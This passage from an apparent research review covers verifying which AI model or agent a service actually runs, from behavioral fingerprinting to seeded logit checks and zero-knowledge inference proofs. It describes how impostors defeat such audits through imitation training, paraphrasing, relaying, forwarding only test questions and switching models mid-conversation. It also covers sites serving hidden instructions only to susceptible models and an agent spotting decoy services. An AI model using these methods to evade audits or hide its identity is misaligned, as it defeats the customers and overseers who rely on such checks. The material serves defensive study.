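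The team wrote its rules in advance, using default settings from the source code of about 20 harnesses. In a trial with four of them, the rules identified the correct harness in 92% of runs. In 44% of runs, the identification was based on at least one firm sign and was always correct. In the rest, it depended on weaker signs, which the model can produce itself, for instance by setting its own time limit for a command. One of the four harnesses, Claude Code, ran only with Claude Opus 5, so the trial can't fully separate the effects of the harness from those of the model for that pair.

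Default settings are easier to document than a model's habits because anyone can read the settings in open-source code. But an operator can change them, and an update may change them without warning.

### From attribution to authentication

An investigator who wants to know what attacked a server can use an answer that is right nine times out of ten. Such answers help investigators track which models and harnesses attackers prefer, and a mistake does little harm if other evidence corrects it. But a marketplace that turned away one in ten genuine assistants would annoy many customers. None of these trials measured how often an agent that deliberately imitated another would be accepted as the real one.

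FP-Agent also works from a closed list, so it would give a new agent the name of one on the list. Lugoloobi and colleagues tried to detect unlisted models by leaving out each of the 14 in turn. They measured the probability that a session from the missing model looks more unfamiliar than one from a listed model, which would be 50% by chance. It was above 60% for most models and reached 84% for GPT-5.4. For Seed-2.0-Lite, the easiest model to recognize when it was on the list, the probability was below 50% on three of the four task sets, meaning its sessions usually looked more familiar than those of the listed models.

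More candidates also make recognition harder. In the same study, macro F1 fell from about 97% with two models to between 74% and 78% with 14. The market has hundreds of models, many of them closely related.

References also become outdated. ChatGPT Agent's browser attributes changed during the FP-Agent measurements, probably because of updates, and Kang and colleagues didn't test their classifier on later versions of any agent. Retraining a classifier takes seconds, but it requires new sessions, and collecting the original sessions for the 14 models took about three days and $2,890 in fees.

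A cooperative customer can remove several of these difficulties. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents LIDAR, a method for developers whose coding agent runs on their own computer but calls a remote model. The developer controls the harness, the tasks and the log, so only the model is in doubt. LIDAR gives the model short programming jobs that show whether it checks its edits, how it recovers from a temporary failure and what it does when the tests contradict the specification. It then compares the log with references recorded in the same harness.

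LIDAR picked the right model out of 24 in 91% to 99% of cases, depending on the harness. When the trial included unlisted models from the same families, its balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on listed and unlisted models) was about 80%. The method can therefore return three verdicts: the behavior supports the claimed identity, contradicts it, or matches no known model well enough.

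Suppose LIDAR is right 80% of the time on both listed and unlisted models, and that 50 of 1,000 services secretly use an unlisted substitute. It would return the third verdict, "unknown", for 40 of the 50 substitutes, but also for up to 190 of the 950 honest services. Most "unknown" verdicts could therefore be about honest services. Wang and colleagues present all three verdicts as behavioral evidence, not as attestation of the weights.

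The marketplace doesn't have the developer's control, because the visitor brings the harness and chooses the task. Behavior probably helps the marketplace question a claim more than confirm one. If a visitor claims to be the company's assistant but types like Skyvern, the marketplace has reason to ask for stronger proof. A visitor that behaves as expected could still be the fraudster, and Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier would treat two agents with identical software and decision-making as the same.

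### What fingerprinting costs users

Any website can use these methods, including a malicious one. Lugoloobi and colleagues describe their own technique as a security risk, because a site that knows which model is visiting can exploit that model's known weaknesses. They name three dangers:

- **Targeted manipulation.** A page can show hidden instructions only to the model most likely to obey them. Other visitors see a normal page, so an inspector who uses a different model may find nothing.
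- **Inflated bills.** A site can serve confusing or repetitive content that makes a particular model reason at length. The user pays for the extra computation.
- **Selective treatment.** A site can refuse certain models for commercial reasons, or give them misleading content.

The script that collects the data is passive, so the agent gets no direct sign that a site is identifying it. To protect users, the team tried adding random delays between actions and having the agent follow a fixed browsing procedure. Both confused a classifier trained on normal sessions. The fixed procedure cut the classifier's macro F1 from 92% to 44%, but retraining it on sessions that followed the procedure raised the score to 96%. Retraining also restored most of the accuracy lost to the delays.

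People also lose some privacy. To distinguish agents from humans, a site has to record how its human visitors type, scroll and move the mouse, and these records can identify individuals. Kang and colleagues cite a study of more than 150,000 web users in which a person lost 78% to 85% of their anonymity within the first minute of a browsing session.

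## Can an impostor pass the test?

Most of the error rates given so far come from trials with zero-effort impostors, which didn't try to pass as another model. A dishonest operator can try to fool the test. An operator who has taken someone else's model wants to hide which model is running. A reseller who charges for M but runs a cheaper model wants that model to imitate M. The fraudster in the marketplace example can send each question to the real M and pass on its reply.

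Hiding makes a test miss a true match. It can help a model evade a verifier who is looking for it, such as an owner hunting for stolen copies or a website that blocks certain agents, but it doesn't help a visitor that has to prove it is M. Imitation and borrowing cause false acceptances, which are the greater danger for the marketplace and customers.

### Hiding which model is running

Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, tested ten methods that owners use to recognize copies of their models. Most plant secret answers during training or, like TRAP, search for unusual questions, and one plants a watermark. The researchers played a dishonest host who has the model's weights and knows how the owner's method works, but doesn't know the secret questions. The host also has to keep the model useful enough to be worth taking.

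For eight of the ten methods, the researchers made all of the owner's checks fail. For the other two, the failure rate was 94% for EditMF, which teaches the model invented facts about fictional novels, and 65% for the watermark. The models usually kept more than 90% of their accuracy on four benchmarks. These are the researchers' best results for each method, and some failure rates were lower in other settings, such as about 70% for EditMF on a Llama model. The researchers tested only models with about 8 billion weights or fewer.

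Nasery and colleagues trace the failures to four weaknesses:

- Exact matching. The owner looks for one particular answer, so a host who alters the output slightly can make the check fail.
- Overconfidence. A model gives a memorized answer with far more certainty than an ordinary one, and a host who has the weights can see this. Planting the answer less firmly doesn't solve the problem, because later training would then erase it.
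- Unnatural questions. Optimized questions look like gibberish. A small language model can separate them almost perfectly from real users' requests, and the host can refuse to answer them.
- Shared statistics. Watermarked answers have a common pattern, and it leaks into answers on other subjects. About 35% of texts generated without any reference to the watermark's subject still showed it, so a host can learn the pattern and weaken it.

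The watermark held up best because it doesn't depend on a fixed answer, and an owner can partly make up for a weakened signal by asking more questions.

A host can also disguise a model's general style. Kurian and colleagues had a second model reword every answer before LLMmap saw it. This cut LLMmap's success rate on the nine original models from between 90% and 100% to between 5% and 45%, depending on the model. With the most effective rewording instructions, LLMmap was right 24% of the time overall and named the rewording model another 17% of the time. The reworded answers stayed close in meaning to the originals, averaging 0.956 on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match. That score mostly reflects the subject and general sense, so it doesn't show whether every answer was still correct. The host also has to pay for a second model on every request.

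Telling a model to hide its name does much less to disguise it. In the trial by Pasquini and colleagues, agents given this instruction kept nearly all of their recognizable style. An agent can also hide by avoiding the test. Pasquini's team cites a hacking agent that recognized decoy services 97% of the time when its instructions listed the warning signs, and 19% of the time otherwise.

### Imitating a stronger model

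Imitating a specific model is harder than hiding a model's identity, because the answers have to resemble those of the imitated model. Zhang, Li and Wang (2026), in *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*, tested whether a provider could do this with a small amount of extra training. Their method, GhostPrint, trains a weak model to answer test questions like a stronger one. The provider knows which test the customer uses and what kind of questions it contains, but not the exact questions.

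The researchers used three tests. One was LLMmap, which matches answers to stored signatures. Another was a style classifier that had learned to tell the weak model from the strong one by their answers to everyday requests. The third was the two-sample test based on the MMD, with only ten answers to a single question. The table gives the share of trials in which each system passed as the larger model:

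| Weak model and claimed model | Test | Weak model, unchanged | Imitator | Genuine model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B as Gemma 7B | LLMmap | 12% | 95% | 92% |
| | Style classifier | 7.2% | 58.5% | 98.8% |
| | Two-sample test | 6.7% | 23.3% | 100% |
| Qwen2 1.5B as Qwen2 7B | LLMmap | 4% | 76% | 81% |
| | Style classifier | 7.4% | 71.3% | 98.6% |
| | Two-sample test | 33.3% | 40% | 96.7% |
| Phi-3-mini as Phi-3-medium | LLMmap | 6% | 80% | 91% |
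| | Style classifier | 28.8% | 64% | 77.2% |
| | Two-sample test | 43.3% | 60% | 96.7% |

The small Gemma model passed LLMmap slightly more often than the model it was imitating. But each figure for an imitator is the best result from six versions, and no single version did this well on every test. The Gemma version that passed LLMmap 95% of the time passed the style classifier only 31.2% of the time and the two-sample test 13.3% of the time. The version that did best on those two tests passed LLMmap only 19% of the time.

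Zhang, Li and Wang then combined the training for all three tests in one model. The combined Gemma imitator passed LLMmap in 86% of trials, the style classifier in 54.8% and the two-sample test in 16.7%. If the three results are independent, it would pass all of them about 8% of the time, compared with about 91% for the genuine model. Using several different tests therefore makes imitation much harder.

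The two-sample test also did badly here partly because ten answers are too few. Even the unchanged Phi-3-mini, which was not imitating anything, passed as the larger model in 43.3% of trials. With 1,000 answers, the test rejected every imitator. The hardest to reject, a version of Phi-3-mini, passed more than half the time until the sample exceeded 300 answers.

Whether a model could pass as one from another family depended on the test. LLMmap accepted a Gemma 2B model as Qwen2 7B in 0% of trials and a Qwen2 1.5B model as Gemma 7B in 6%. The style classifier accepted the same imitations in 95.2% and 96.7% of trials. This is probably because LLMmap picks the nearest of 52 models, while the style classifier chooses between only two. An imitator can fool the classifier if its style is closer to the claimed model's than to its own original style, even if it is still far from both.

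The imitators did not gain any of the stronger models' ability. The Gemma imitator solved 8.7% of a set of school math problems, while the genuine 7B model solved 49.6%. Twenty such problems would usually tell them apart. The Phi-3 models scored closer together, at 78.0% and 85.5%, so a customer would need about 280 problems to keep the chances of accepting an impostor and of rejecting the genuine model both near 5%. Adding an ability test to a fingerprint is therefore useful when the substitute is much weaker.

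### Why a short test is easier to match

Zhang, Li and Wang also argue that a much smaller model can't imitate a larger one perfectly. A neural network processes text by repeatedly multiplying lists of numbers by large tables of weights, called matrices. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in which its output can vary. Suppose one matrix in the strong model has rank k₁ and the corresponding matrix in the weak model has rank k₂. GhostPrint's low-compute training method adds a correction of rank at most r, so the corrected matrix has rank at most k₂ + r. If k₂ + r is less than k₁, the two matrices can't be equal, and some inputs will produce different outputs.

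For example, if the strong model has rank 100 and the imitator has rank 60, a correction of rank 16 raises the imitator's rank to at most 76. The imitator then can't match the strong model in at least 24 directions.

But a short test may never reach those directions. The correction can remove the difference for every test question if the questions vary in no more than r directions, or if the verifier's classifier uses no more than r features of the output. LLMmap's questions concentrate on a few subjects, such as the model's name and maker, which may explain why GhostPrint matched its answers so well. Varied questions and a more detailed comparison make imitation harder.

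The proof covers a single matrix. A real model has many, with other operations between them, and the verifier sees only the final text. A provider could also use more compute in training than the proof allows. The argument makes perfect imitation by a much smaller model implausible but doesn't rule it out, and it gives no estimate of how many questions would expose the imitator.

The experiments also covered only models from 2024 with 1.5 to 14 billion weights, because the researchers couldn't afford to test larger ones. The results don't show whether a cheap current model could pass as an expensive one.

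### A disguise taken from the conversation

Experiments with current models show that a substitute can pick up another model's style without training. *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) studied conversations in which one model wrote the first four replies and another wrote the rest. The second model tended to continue in the style of the first.

A dishonest reseller has a financial reason to switch models partway through a conversation. The customer's software resends the whole conversation with each new message, so later messages cost the most. In Tian's eight-turn conversations, the last four turns accounted for 79% of the text sent to the model, and switching after the fourth turn cut the bill by 52% to 61%.

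A classifier recognized DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as a substitute for Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 97% of cases, but in only 72% after such a switch. Detection of Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model from the same company, fell from 87% to 54%. When the claimed model was GPT-6.1 Sol, detection of DeepSeek fell only from 98% to 92%. Retraining the classifier on switched conversations raised detection of DeepSeek to 83%, but didn't help with a substitute missing from the training data.

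Tian found that the substitute imitated the style of the earlier replies rather than copying their text. When another model paraphrased those replies, much of the resemblance disappeared. When Tian rewrote them in the style of a third model, the substitute's replies shifted toward that model's style instead.

Direct questions, such as requests for a random number, still exposed every substitute, but a long conversation changes how a genuine model answers them too. With thresholds set on fresh conversations, the random-number test flagged the genuine Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 28% of long sessions and the genuine Gemma-3-27B in all of them. The two-sample test, which also used fresh conversations as its reference, rejected each of the nine genuine models in at least 55% of trials.

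Tian's solution, LINEUP, compares the service's reply with official replies to the same conversation. The auditor sends the conversation so far to the official M four times and ranks all five replies by how much they resemble M's writing. If the service is honest, its reply is equally likely to take any of the five places, so it comes last one time in five. An honest service would come last on four turns in a row once in 625 times. After four turns, LINEUP detected 81% of the substitutions and flagged 5.6% of the honest sessions, at a cost of about 45 cents for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

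A service that knows how LINEUP scores replies can generate several and send the one most similar to M's. In a trial with smaller models, choosing the best of eight lowered detection from 90% to 78%. It also makes each reply eight times as expensive to produce, which reduces the profit from cheating.

An impostor also has to fake every signal that the verifier checks. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026) describes a test service that claimed to run GLM-5.3 but ran Kimi, a model from another company. Services report how many tokens each request contained, and models divide text into tokens differently, so the counts can reveal a substitute. The test service forged its counts and passed this check every time. But when the auditor asked the service what model it was, it answered Kimi, and the contradiction raised an alarm. An impostor could avoid this by telling the model to give a false name.

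### Borrowing the genuine model's answers

An impostor who relays questions to the real AI doesn't need to imitate it. In Conway's puzzle, a girl plays chess against two grandmasters by passing each one's moves to the other. Harder chess problems would not expose her, because a grandmaster would solve them for her.

In the AI version, the verifier is one grandmaster and the genuine model, M, is the other. The impostor passes the verifier's questions to M and returns M's answers. Every answer is fresh, correct and in M's style, so LLMmap, the two-sample test and any other comparison with M will accept the impostor.

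*Distance-bounding facing both mafia and distance frauds* (2014) distinguishes two versions of this attack. In mafia fraud, the attacker relays messages between two honest parties without their knowledge. In terrorist fraud, the real prover knowingly helps the attacker. Buying M's answers is a form of mafia fraud, since M's developer sells answers to many customers and can't tell which of them are relaying someone else's test. The attack is easier than in chess, because the attacker doesn't have to find a willing grandmaster.

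Whether a relay is dishonest depends on the claim. A customer who buys M through a reseller expects the reseller to pass every question to M. The marketplace, however, wants to know whether it is dealing with the company's own deployment, and answers relayed from M don't prove that it is.

A reseller can cheat a customer by relaying only the test questions to M. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) argues that a public list of questions can't prevent this, because the reseller can keep a copy of the list, send any question on it to M and send everything else to the substitute. It then passes every test drawn from the list, however many questions the customer asks and however good the statistics are. If 300 of its million daily requests are test questions, it pays for M on only 0.03% of its traffic.

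Keeping the questions secret doesn't help much if they look like test questions. Tian trained a simple classifier on several common kinds, including questions about identity and requests for random numbers. It recognized 98% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of real users' requests. *KBF*, a method that asks about facts at the edge of a model's knowledge, was an exception. The classifier recognized none of its questions before seeing an example, and 40% after seeing one.

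*CertClaim* (Lu, Yang et al., 2026) found the same pattern with coding agents. A classifier that had seen ten leaked audits recognized at least 99.6% of audits built from invented programming tasks, but at most 1.1% of those built from real problems in the same software projects that other customers were working on. The latter result was hardly better than guessing, since the classifier also flagged 1% of ordinary requests.

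A service doesn't have to recognize every test question to pass. In another trial by Lu and colleagues, the service answered half of one kind of test request with the genuine model. The share of audits that detected a 4-bit copy of the model fell from 100% to 15%.

The GhostPrint study also tested selective forwarding for comparison with its own method. Forwarding recognized questions let the weak models pass LLMmap in 35% to 70% of trials. It made no difference to the style classifier's results, because that classifier uses everyday requests that the service had no reason to forward. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) had already recommended ordinary-looking questions for this reason. LINEUP goes further by using the customer's real conversation as the test.

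### Can response time expose a relay?

A relayed message has farther to travel, so it should arrive later. In 1994, Brands and Chaum used this fact to design distance-bounding protocols, which now help protect contactless payment cards and wireless car keys. *Association-based Privacy Attacks in Wireless Protocols* (2026) gives the longest response time that the verifier should accept:

Time limit = 2 × d ÷ c + t

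Here d is the greatest distance allowed between the two devices, c is the speed of light and t is the time the prover needs to compute its answer.

Suppose a car should open only if its key is within 3 meters, and the key needs 100 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) to answer. A radio signal covers the 6 meters there and back in 20 nanoseconds, so the car allows 120 nanoseconds for a reply. If a thief relays the signal to a key 150 meters away, the travel time alone is 1,000 nanoseconds, and the car stays locked.

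A thief standing next to the car could try to answer without waiting for the real key. The protocol therefore repeats the exchange many times, each time with a one-bit challenge and a one-bit answer. A thief who guesses has a (1/2)ⁿ chance of getting n answers right, or about one in a million for 20 rounds. One well-known protocol has a higher bound on a relay's success, (3/4)ⁿ, or about 0.3% for 20 rounds. According to *Shedding Light on RFID Distance Bounding Protocols and Terrorist Fraud Attacks* (2009), the key can lower this bound to (1/2)ⁿ by signing or encrypting the bits exchanged.

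The method works only if the prover's computing time is short and predictable. *Comparing Distance Bounding Protocols* points out that the method doesn't detect a relay directly, only an unexpected delay. If the computation is heavy, an attacker may be able to speed up the prover's device and use the time saved to offset the relay's delay. Designers therefore keep the timed computation as light as possible.

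A language model's answers take heavy computation, and the time this takes is hard to predict. The agent in the aCAPTCHA trial took a median of about 7 seconds per round. If answer times vary by 1 second, the verifier's distance estimate varies by 150,000 kilometers, almost four times the Earth's circumference.

Averaging over many answers isn't a practical way to detect a relay. Suppose the genuine service takes 7 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1 second, and the relay adds 50 milliseconds. The verifier would need to time about 4,300 answers to detect that delay with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 5% risk of missing the relay. Even then, a 1% slowdown in the genuine service from heavier traffic would add 70 milliseconds, more than the relay does. An impostor could also pay for faster processing and answer sooner than the verifier expects.

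The verifier also cannot limit how far away the assistant may be. A car key should be near its car, but a genuine shopping assistant can run in any data center, and its harness may already send each question to a model on another continent. A time limit can exclude a person who relays messages slowly, but not a program that forwards them.

### Tying an answer to one connection

Channel binding, in which the prover signs the nonce together with an identifier of its encrypted connection, prevents relaying without measuring time. In the marketplace example, a fraudster would need two connections, say 4471 to the marketplace and 9026 to the company's real assistant. The fraudster forwards the marketplace's nonce to the assistant, whose software signs it together with 9026. The marketplace expects a signature over 4471, so it rejects the answer. Changing the number would invalidate the signature,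 and the fraudster can't make a new one without the company's private key.

The marketplace can't replace the key with a question to the model. It could try to tie the answer to the connection by asking its visitor for a short poem that contains the number 4471. But the fraudster can send M the same request, and M will write the poem for any customer. The request doesn't show which connection it originally came from, and M has no reason to refuse it. The company's signing software reads the identifier from its own connection, not from the person asking. Channel binding works because the key is used only under this rule and the fraudster can't buy or copy it. Hardware reports need a similar link to the connection, because an impostor can borrow those too.

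Channel binding also fails when a legitimate intermediary stands between the two parties. A customer who reaches M through a reseller is connected only to the reseller, so an identifier signed by M's developer would never match. In this case, the developer can sign the answer instead. *Rewriting the Response Path* (2026) proposes this for agents that receive model answers through a relay service. Such a relay can replace the model's command with another in the same format and style, so checking the content won't reveal the change. Under the proposal, the model's provider signs the part of the answer that the agent will act on, and the agent checks the signature before acting.

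### What a passed test establishes

Passing a behavioral test shows that, at the time of the test, the respondent could produce or obtain answers that the test couldn't distinguish from M's. It doesn't show where the answers came from. *KBF* (2026) similarly describes its result as a fingerprint of the service that a customer reaches, not of the weights alone, and *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) claims to assess only the service's behavior.

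This is not enough for the marketplace, because the fraudster there is willing to pay for M on every request. Better questions would not change that.

A customer is in a stronger position, because a dishonest reseller profits from cheating only when it doesn't use M. If the customer tests with ordinary requests, at unpredictable times during real work, the reseller can't tell which requests are tests. A good enough imitation might still pass, and so might a small share of substituted answers. Otherwise, the reseller can keep passing only by answering with M nearly all the time, which is what the customer paid for.

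## Can the computation behind an answer be checked?

Behavioral tests compare answers, so an impostor can pass them by imitating the real model well or by obtaining answers from it. A verifier can also check the calculation that produced an answer. The simplest way is to repeat it, which requires the model's weights. This suits customers who pay a hosting service for access to an open model, because anyone can download its weights, and developers who want to monitor their own servers, because they have the weights of their own closed models.

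### Repeating the calculation

At each position in a text, a language model calculates a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The software then picks a token at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely to be picked, using a generator that produces the same numbers whenever it starts from the same seed. A verifier who knows the seed can repeat both the calculation and the draw, and should get the same tokens.

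In practice, some tokens differ even when the provider is honest. Computers round the result of each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and the order of the additions varies with the processor and the batch of requests. One changed token can change the rest of the answer. *DiFR* cites an experiment in which Qwen3-235B answered one prompt 1,000 times, always choosing the most probable token, and gave 80 different answers.

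To avoid this, the verifier in *DiFR*'s method feeds the prompt and the provider's finished answer into its own copy of M instead of writing a new answer. A single pass, called prefill, gives the logits at every position. Prefill often processes three to five times as many tokens per second as writing does.

Many serving programs make the random draw by adding a random number, known as Gumbel noise, to each logit and choosing the token with the highest total. The verifier recreates the noise from the seed and scores each of the provider's tokens:

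Total = logit + temperature × noise

Score = highest total − total of the provider's token

Suppose the temperature is 1 and the logits are 2.0 for red, 1.5 for blue and 0.5 for green. The seed gives noise of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.3, so the totals are 2.1, 2.2 and 0.8, and the verifier expects blue. It scores the token the provider sent by how far its total falls below blue's, which gives 0 for blue, 0.1 for red and 1.4 for green. Rounding could easily explain a score of 0.1 but seldom explains one of 1.4. The verifier caps extreme scores, averages the rest over many tokens and compares the average with a threshold set from honest runs.

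More than 98% of tokens typically match exactly, which leaves a dishonest provider little freedom. Without the seed, a verifier can only measure how improbable the tokens are on average. The researchers defeated that simpler check by adjusting a compressed model's temperature until its average matched the original's. The same trick did not defeat the seeded test, Token-DiFR.

### How many tokens the check needs

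The researchers tried Token-DiFR on three open models, comparing honest setups, which used different processors, with setups that changed one thing. The table shows the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three. Each figure is the probability that a batch from the altered setup looks more suspicious than an honest batch, so 50% is chance.

| Change | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
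|---|---|---|---|
| Different seed | 99.99% | 100% | 100% |
| Weights compressed to 4 bits | 97.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Stored record of earlier tokens compressed to 8 bits | 83.2% | 97.9% | 100% |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 52.8% | 62.4% | 76.9% |

The researchers consider 5,000 to 10,000 tokens enough for most purposes, which would cost a few cents at a few dollars per million tokens. The test detected the temperature change within a few thousand tokens when the verifier used the same hardware and software as the provider. However, 10,000 tokens make up about 20 long answers, and because the test averages over the whole batch, a pass doesn't confirm each answer.

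The verifier also has to decide which setups count as honest. When the researchers ran Qwen3-30B-A3B with a different software library, the scores rose about as much as with the 8-bit compression. They left those runs out of the honest group, but another verifier might reasonably have kept them.

For ordinary requests, the provider must let customers set the seed and disclose how its software uses it. At temperature zero, nothing is drawn at random, so the verifier needs no seed. In November 2025, the researchers used temperature-zero requests to audit five services that offered Llama 3.1 8B. Groq's answers were close to those of the uncompressed model, and SiliconFlow's were consistent with the 8-bit version it advertised. The other three differed more, but two of them used an older prompt template, which probably explains much of the difference. A dishonest service could evade this kind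 of audit by running the real M only for requests at temperature zero.

### Comparing internal values

Token-DiFR needs many tokens because a slightly altered model still picks the same token more than 95% of the time. Activation-DiFR needs fewer because it compares activations, the intermediate values that a model calculates. The provider reduces the thousands of activations behind a token to a few numbers, using a random projection that both sides derive from a shared seed, and sends these numbers with the answer. The verifier does the same with its own copy of M and measures the distance between the two results. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit compression almost perfectly, and 16 were enough for the 8-bit compression of the stored record.

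Two earlier methods, TOPLOC and SVIP, also use internal values. With TOPLOC, the provider sends an encoded list of the largest activations in the model's final layer. Activation-DiFR needed 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy. SVIP trains a small proxy model to recognize M's internal values. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports that SVIP missed fewer than 5% of substitutions and wrongly flagged fewer than 3% of honest answers.

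| Method | What the verifier needs | What the provider sends with the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Token-DiFR | Weights, full prompt, sampling seed and sampling software | Nothing |
| Activation-DiFR | Weights, full prompt and projection seed | Compressed activations, often under 1 byte per token but up to about 30 in the hardest case |
| TOPLOC | Weights and full prompt | 258 bytes for every 32 tokens |
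| SVIP | A proxy model, which someone with access to M's internal values must train | Internal values |

Matching activations don't show how the provider chose the tokens. A cheap model could write the answer, and the provider could then run M over the finished text to get genuine activations. This can save money because M processes finished text faster than it generates new text, although *DiFR* argues that it saves nothing because the provider still has to run M. If processing text with M costs a quarter as much as generating it, and the cheap model costs a tenth as much as M, the provider pays 25% + 10%, or 35% of the cost of generating the answer with M. Token-DiFR checks the choice of tokens, and *DiFR* recommends using it together with the activation test where confidence matters most.

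Rerunning an answer also requires everything the model read, including any system prompt the operator keeps secret. A customer of a closed model has neither that system prompt nor the weights.

### Proving an answer without revealing the weights

A provider can commit to its weights in advance without publishing them. It combines them with a secret random value and publishes a hash of the result as a commitment. Nobody can feasibly work out the weights from the hash, and the provider can't feasibly find other weights that produce the same hash.

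A zero-knowledge proof can then show that the committed weights produced an answer, without revealing the weights. In Song's system, also named FlashProve-Next, this works as follows:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to its weights, number formats, hidden prompts and rule for choosing tokens.
2. The customer sends a prompt with a fresh nonce, which prevents replay of an old answer and its proof.
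3. The provider runs the model and commits to a record of the intermediate results.
4. A hash of this record, the prompt and the visible answer determines which parts of the calculation the proof must check. The provider therefore can't pick the parts itself.
5. The provider computes the proof. Anyone with the commitment, the prompt, the answer and the proof can check it on an ordinary processor.

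Checking a calculation can take much less computation than repeating it, because a random test exposes most errors. Much of a model's work is matrix multiplication. To check a claim that A × B = C, a verifier can choose a random list of numbers, r, and compare A × (B × r) with C × r. Suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (2, 0) and (1, 3). The correct product has the rows (4, 6) and (10, 12), but the provider claims (4, 6) and (10, 13). With r = (2, 5), B × r is (4, 17) and A × (4, 17) is (38, 80). The false product gives (38, 85), so the verifier rejects the claim.

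Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices the usual way takes a billion multiplications, while this check takes three million. If the arithmetic wraps around at a prime number p, a wrong product passes for at most one in p choices of r. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses a prime of about 2.1 billion for the basic arithmetic and draws the random challenges from a much larger range. Modern systems rely on a related technique, the sumcheck protocol, which also works on committed values that the verifier can't see.

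### What a proof costs

Until recently, such proofs were too slow for practical use. zkLLM, a system from 2024, took 803 seconds to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion weights. Two systems published in November 2026 are much faster.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which Anthropic built with outside cryptographers. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times. According to FlashProve's technical report, which Song cites, on a server with eight H100 processors, proving takes about 71 to 93 times as long per processor as prefill.

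FlashProve works on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model that uses about 16 billion of its 400 billion weights for each token. According to Solberg, a proof takes up about 18.8 megabytes, hides the weights and covers up to 1,024 tokens of text. By default, FlashProve checks only one token, the most probable next one after that text. An optional mode checks every token of an answer by a looser standard. FlashProve doesn't check random draws, and if the provider cuts an answer short, the shortened answer still passes.

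Solberg's own system, Sable, covers every token of the answer, including the random draw and the decision to stop. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as the calculation itself. For 4,096 tokens and a model with 32 billion weights, it takes 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor and costs 6.4 cents. Per weight and token, Sable is 40 to 64 times as fast as zkLLM. Checking a proof takes 19 to 56 seconds on one core of an ordinary processor.

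Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights. Sable therefore suits open models, for which the commitment doesn't need a secret value. A customer who can't afford to run a large open model could still use Sable to check its answers.

Both systems prove an integer approximation of the model, because a proof needs exact arithmetic and servers normally use rounded decimals whose last digits depend on the hardware. Sable's integer version picked the same most probable token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. For two newer models, though, the integer versions scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals in tests of knowledge and school mathematics. FlashProve's version differed from the 16-bit model at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions on two sets of texts, and some of that difference may come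 from its 4-bit weights.

A provider has to serve the integer version to customers, or some of its honest answers will have no valid proof. If each token had an independent 6.8% chance of differing between the two versions, a 50-token answer from the ordinary server would fully match the integer version only about 3% of the time. Failed proofs would also leak information, as Song points out, because whether a proof succeeds depends on the model's hidden calculations.

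### Proving what the server ran

FlashProve-Next removes the integer version. Song, an independent researcher not involved in Anthropic's project, keeps the ordinary server and adds software that records the inputs and outputs of each step, such as a matrix multiplication. The proof recalculates a step from its recorded inputs and checks that the recorded output is within the rounding error the hardware could cause. Because each check starts from recorded inputs, rounding errors don't build up from layer to layer.

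The proof covers only a random sample of steps. If a share σ of the calculation is false, k samples all miss it with this probability:

Chance of a miss = (1 − σ)ᵏ

With σ = 50% and k = 105, the chance that the sample misses every false step is 1 in 2¹⁰⁵. It has to be this small because the provider's own record determines the sample, so a dishonest provider can keep altering the record slightly until the sample misses the false steps. Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts, which leaves a chance of about 2⁶⁴ ÷ 2¹⁰⁵, or one in two trillion. The system takes 105 samples each from the processing of the prompt, the processing of the answer and the choice of tokens, or 315 in all.

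The guarantee applies only if at least half of the work in one of these groups is false. By the same formula, a provider that falsified 10% would go undetected by 105 samples about once in 64,000 attempts, so it could retry until it succeeded. Lowering the threshold to 10% takes 2,073 samples and about 6.6 times as much work.

When Song replaced Qwen3-0.6B with another small model or compressed its weights, both common ways of saving money, at least 68% of the calculation failed the checks, measured by the amount of computing. This is well above the 50% threshold. Under the final rules, which also count later steps that depend on a false one, all of it failed. None of 392,928 honest steps from two small models failed, but that result required changing a default setting in PyTorch, a widely used library. Under the default, 2,268 of 3,024 results from certain steps were outside the permitted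 range, so an honest provider would have failed. Changing this and one other setting slowed the server by 1% to 3%.

Very long texts leave more room for cheating. A model's attention step weighs all the earlier tokens, and many of them barely affect the result. A provider that knew exactly which tokens mattered least could skip 52% to 55% of the calculation at 32,768 tokens and stay within the permitted rounding error. Recording one more number in each attention step reduces this to between 33% and 37%. A real provider would have to guess which tokens to skip, so it would probably save less.

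Song measured the full system only on Qwen3-0.6B, which is tiny by current standards:

| Version | Time to write the answer | Time to prove it | Ratio | Time to check the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 315 samples, chosen by hashing | 3.84 seconds | 3,878 seconds | about 1,009 | 12.0 seconds |
| 153 samples, chosen with an outside seed | 5.54 seconds | 570 seconds | about 103 | 10.8 seconds |

The faster version runs newer software on a better processor, but gives a weaker guarantee of about one in a million. It also needs a customer or auditor to store the provider's commitment to the answer before revealing a random seed.

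These figures have different baselines, so they can't establish that FlashProve-Next has lower overhead than FlashProve. Song's ratios compare proving with writing one answer at a time, which uses a graphics processor inefficiently. The ratio for FlashProve compares proving with prefill, which is much more efficient. If proving were compared with a busy server's work, FlashProve-Next's ratio would probably be well above 103.

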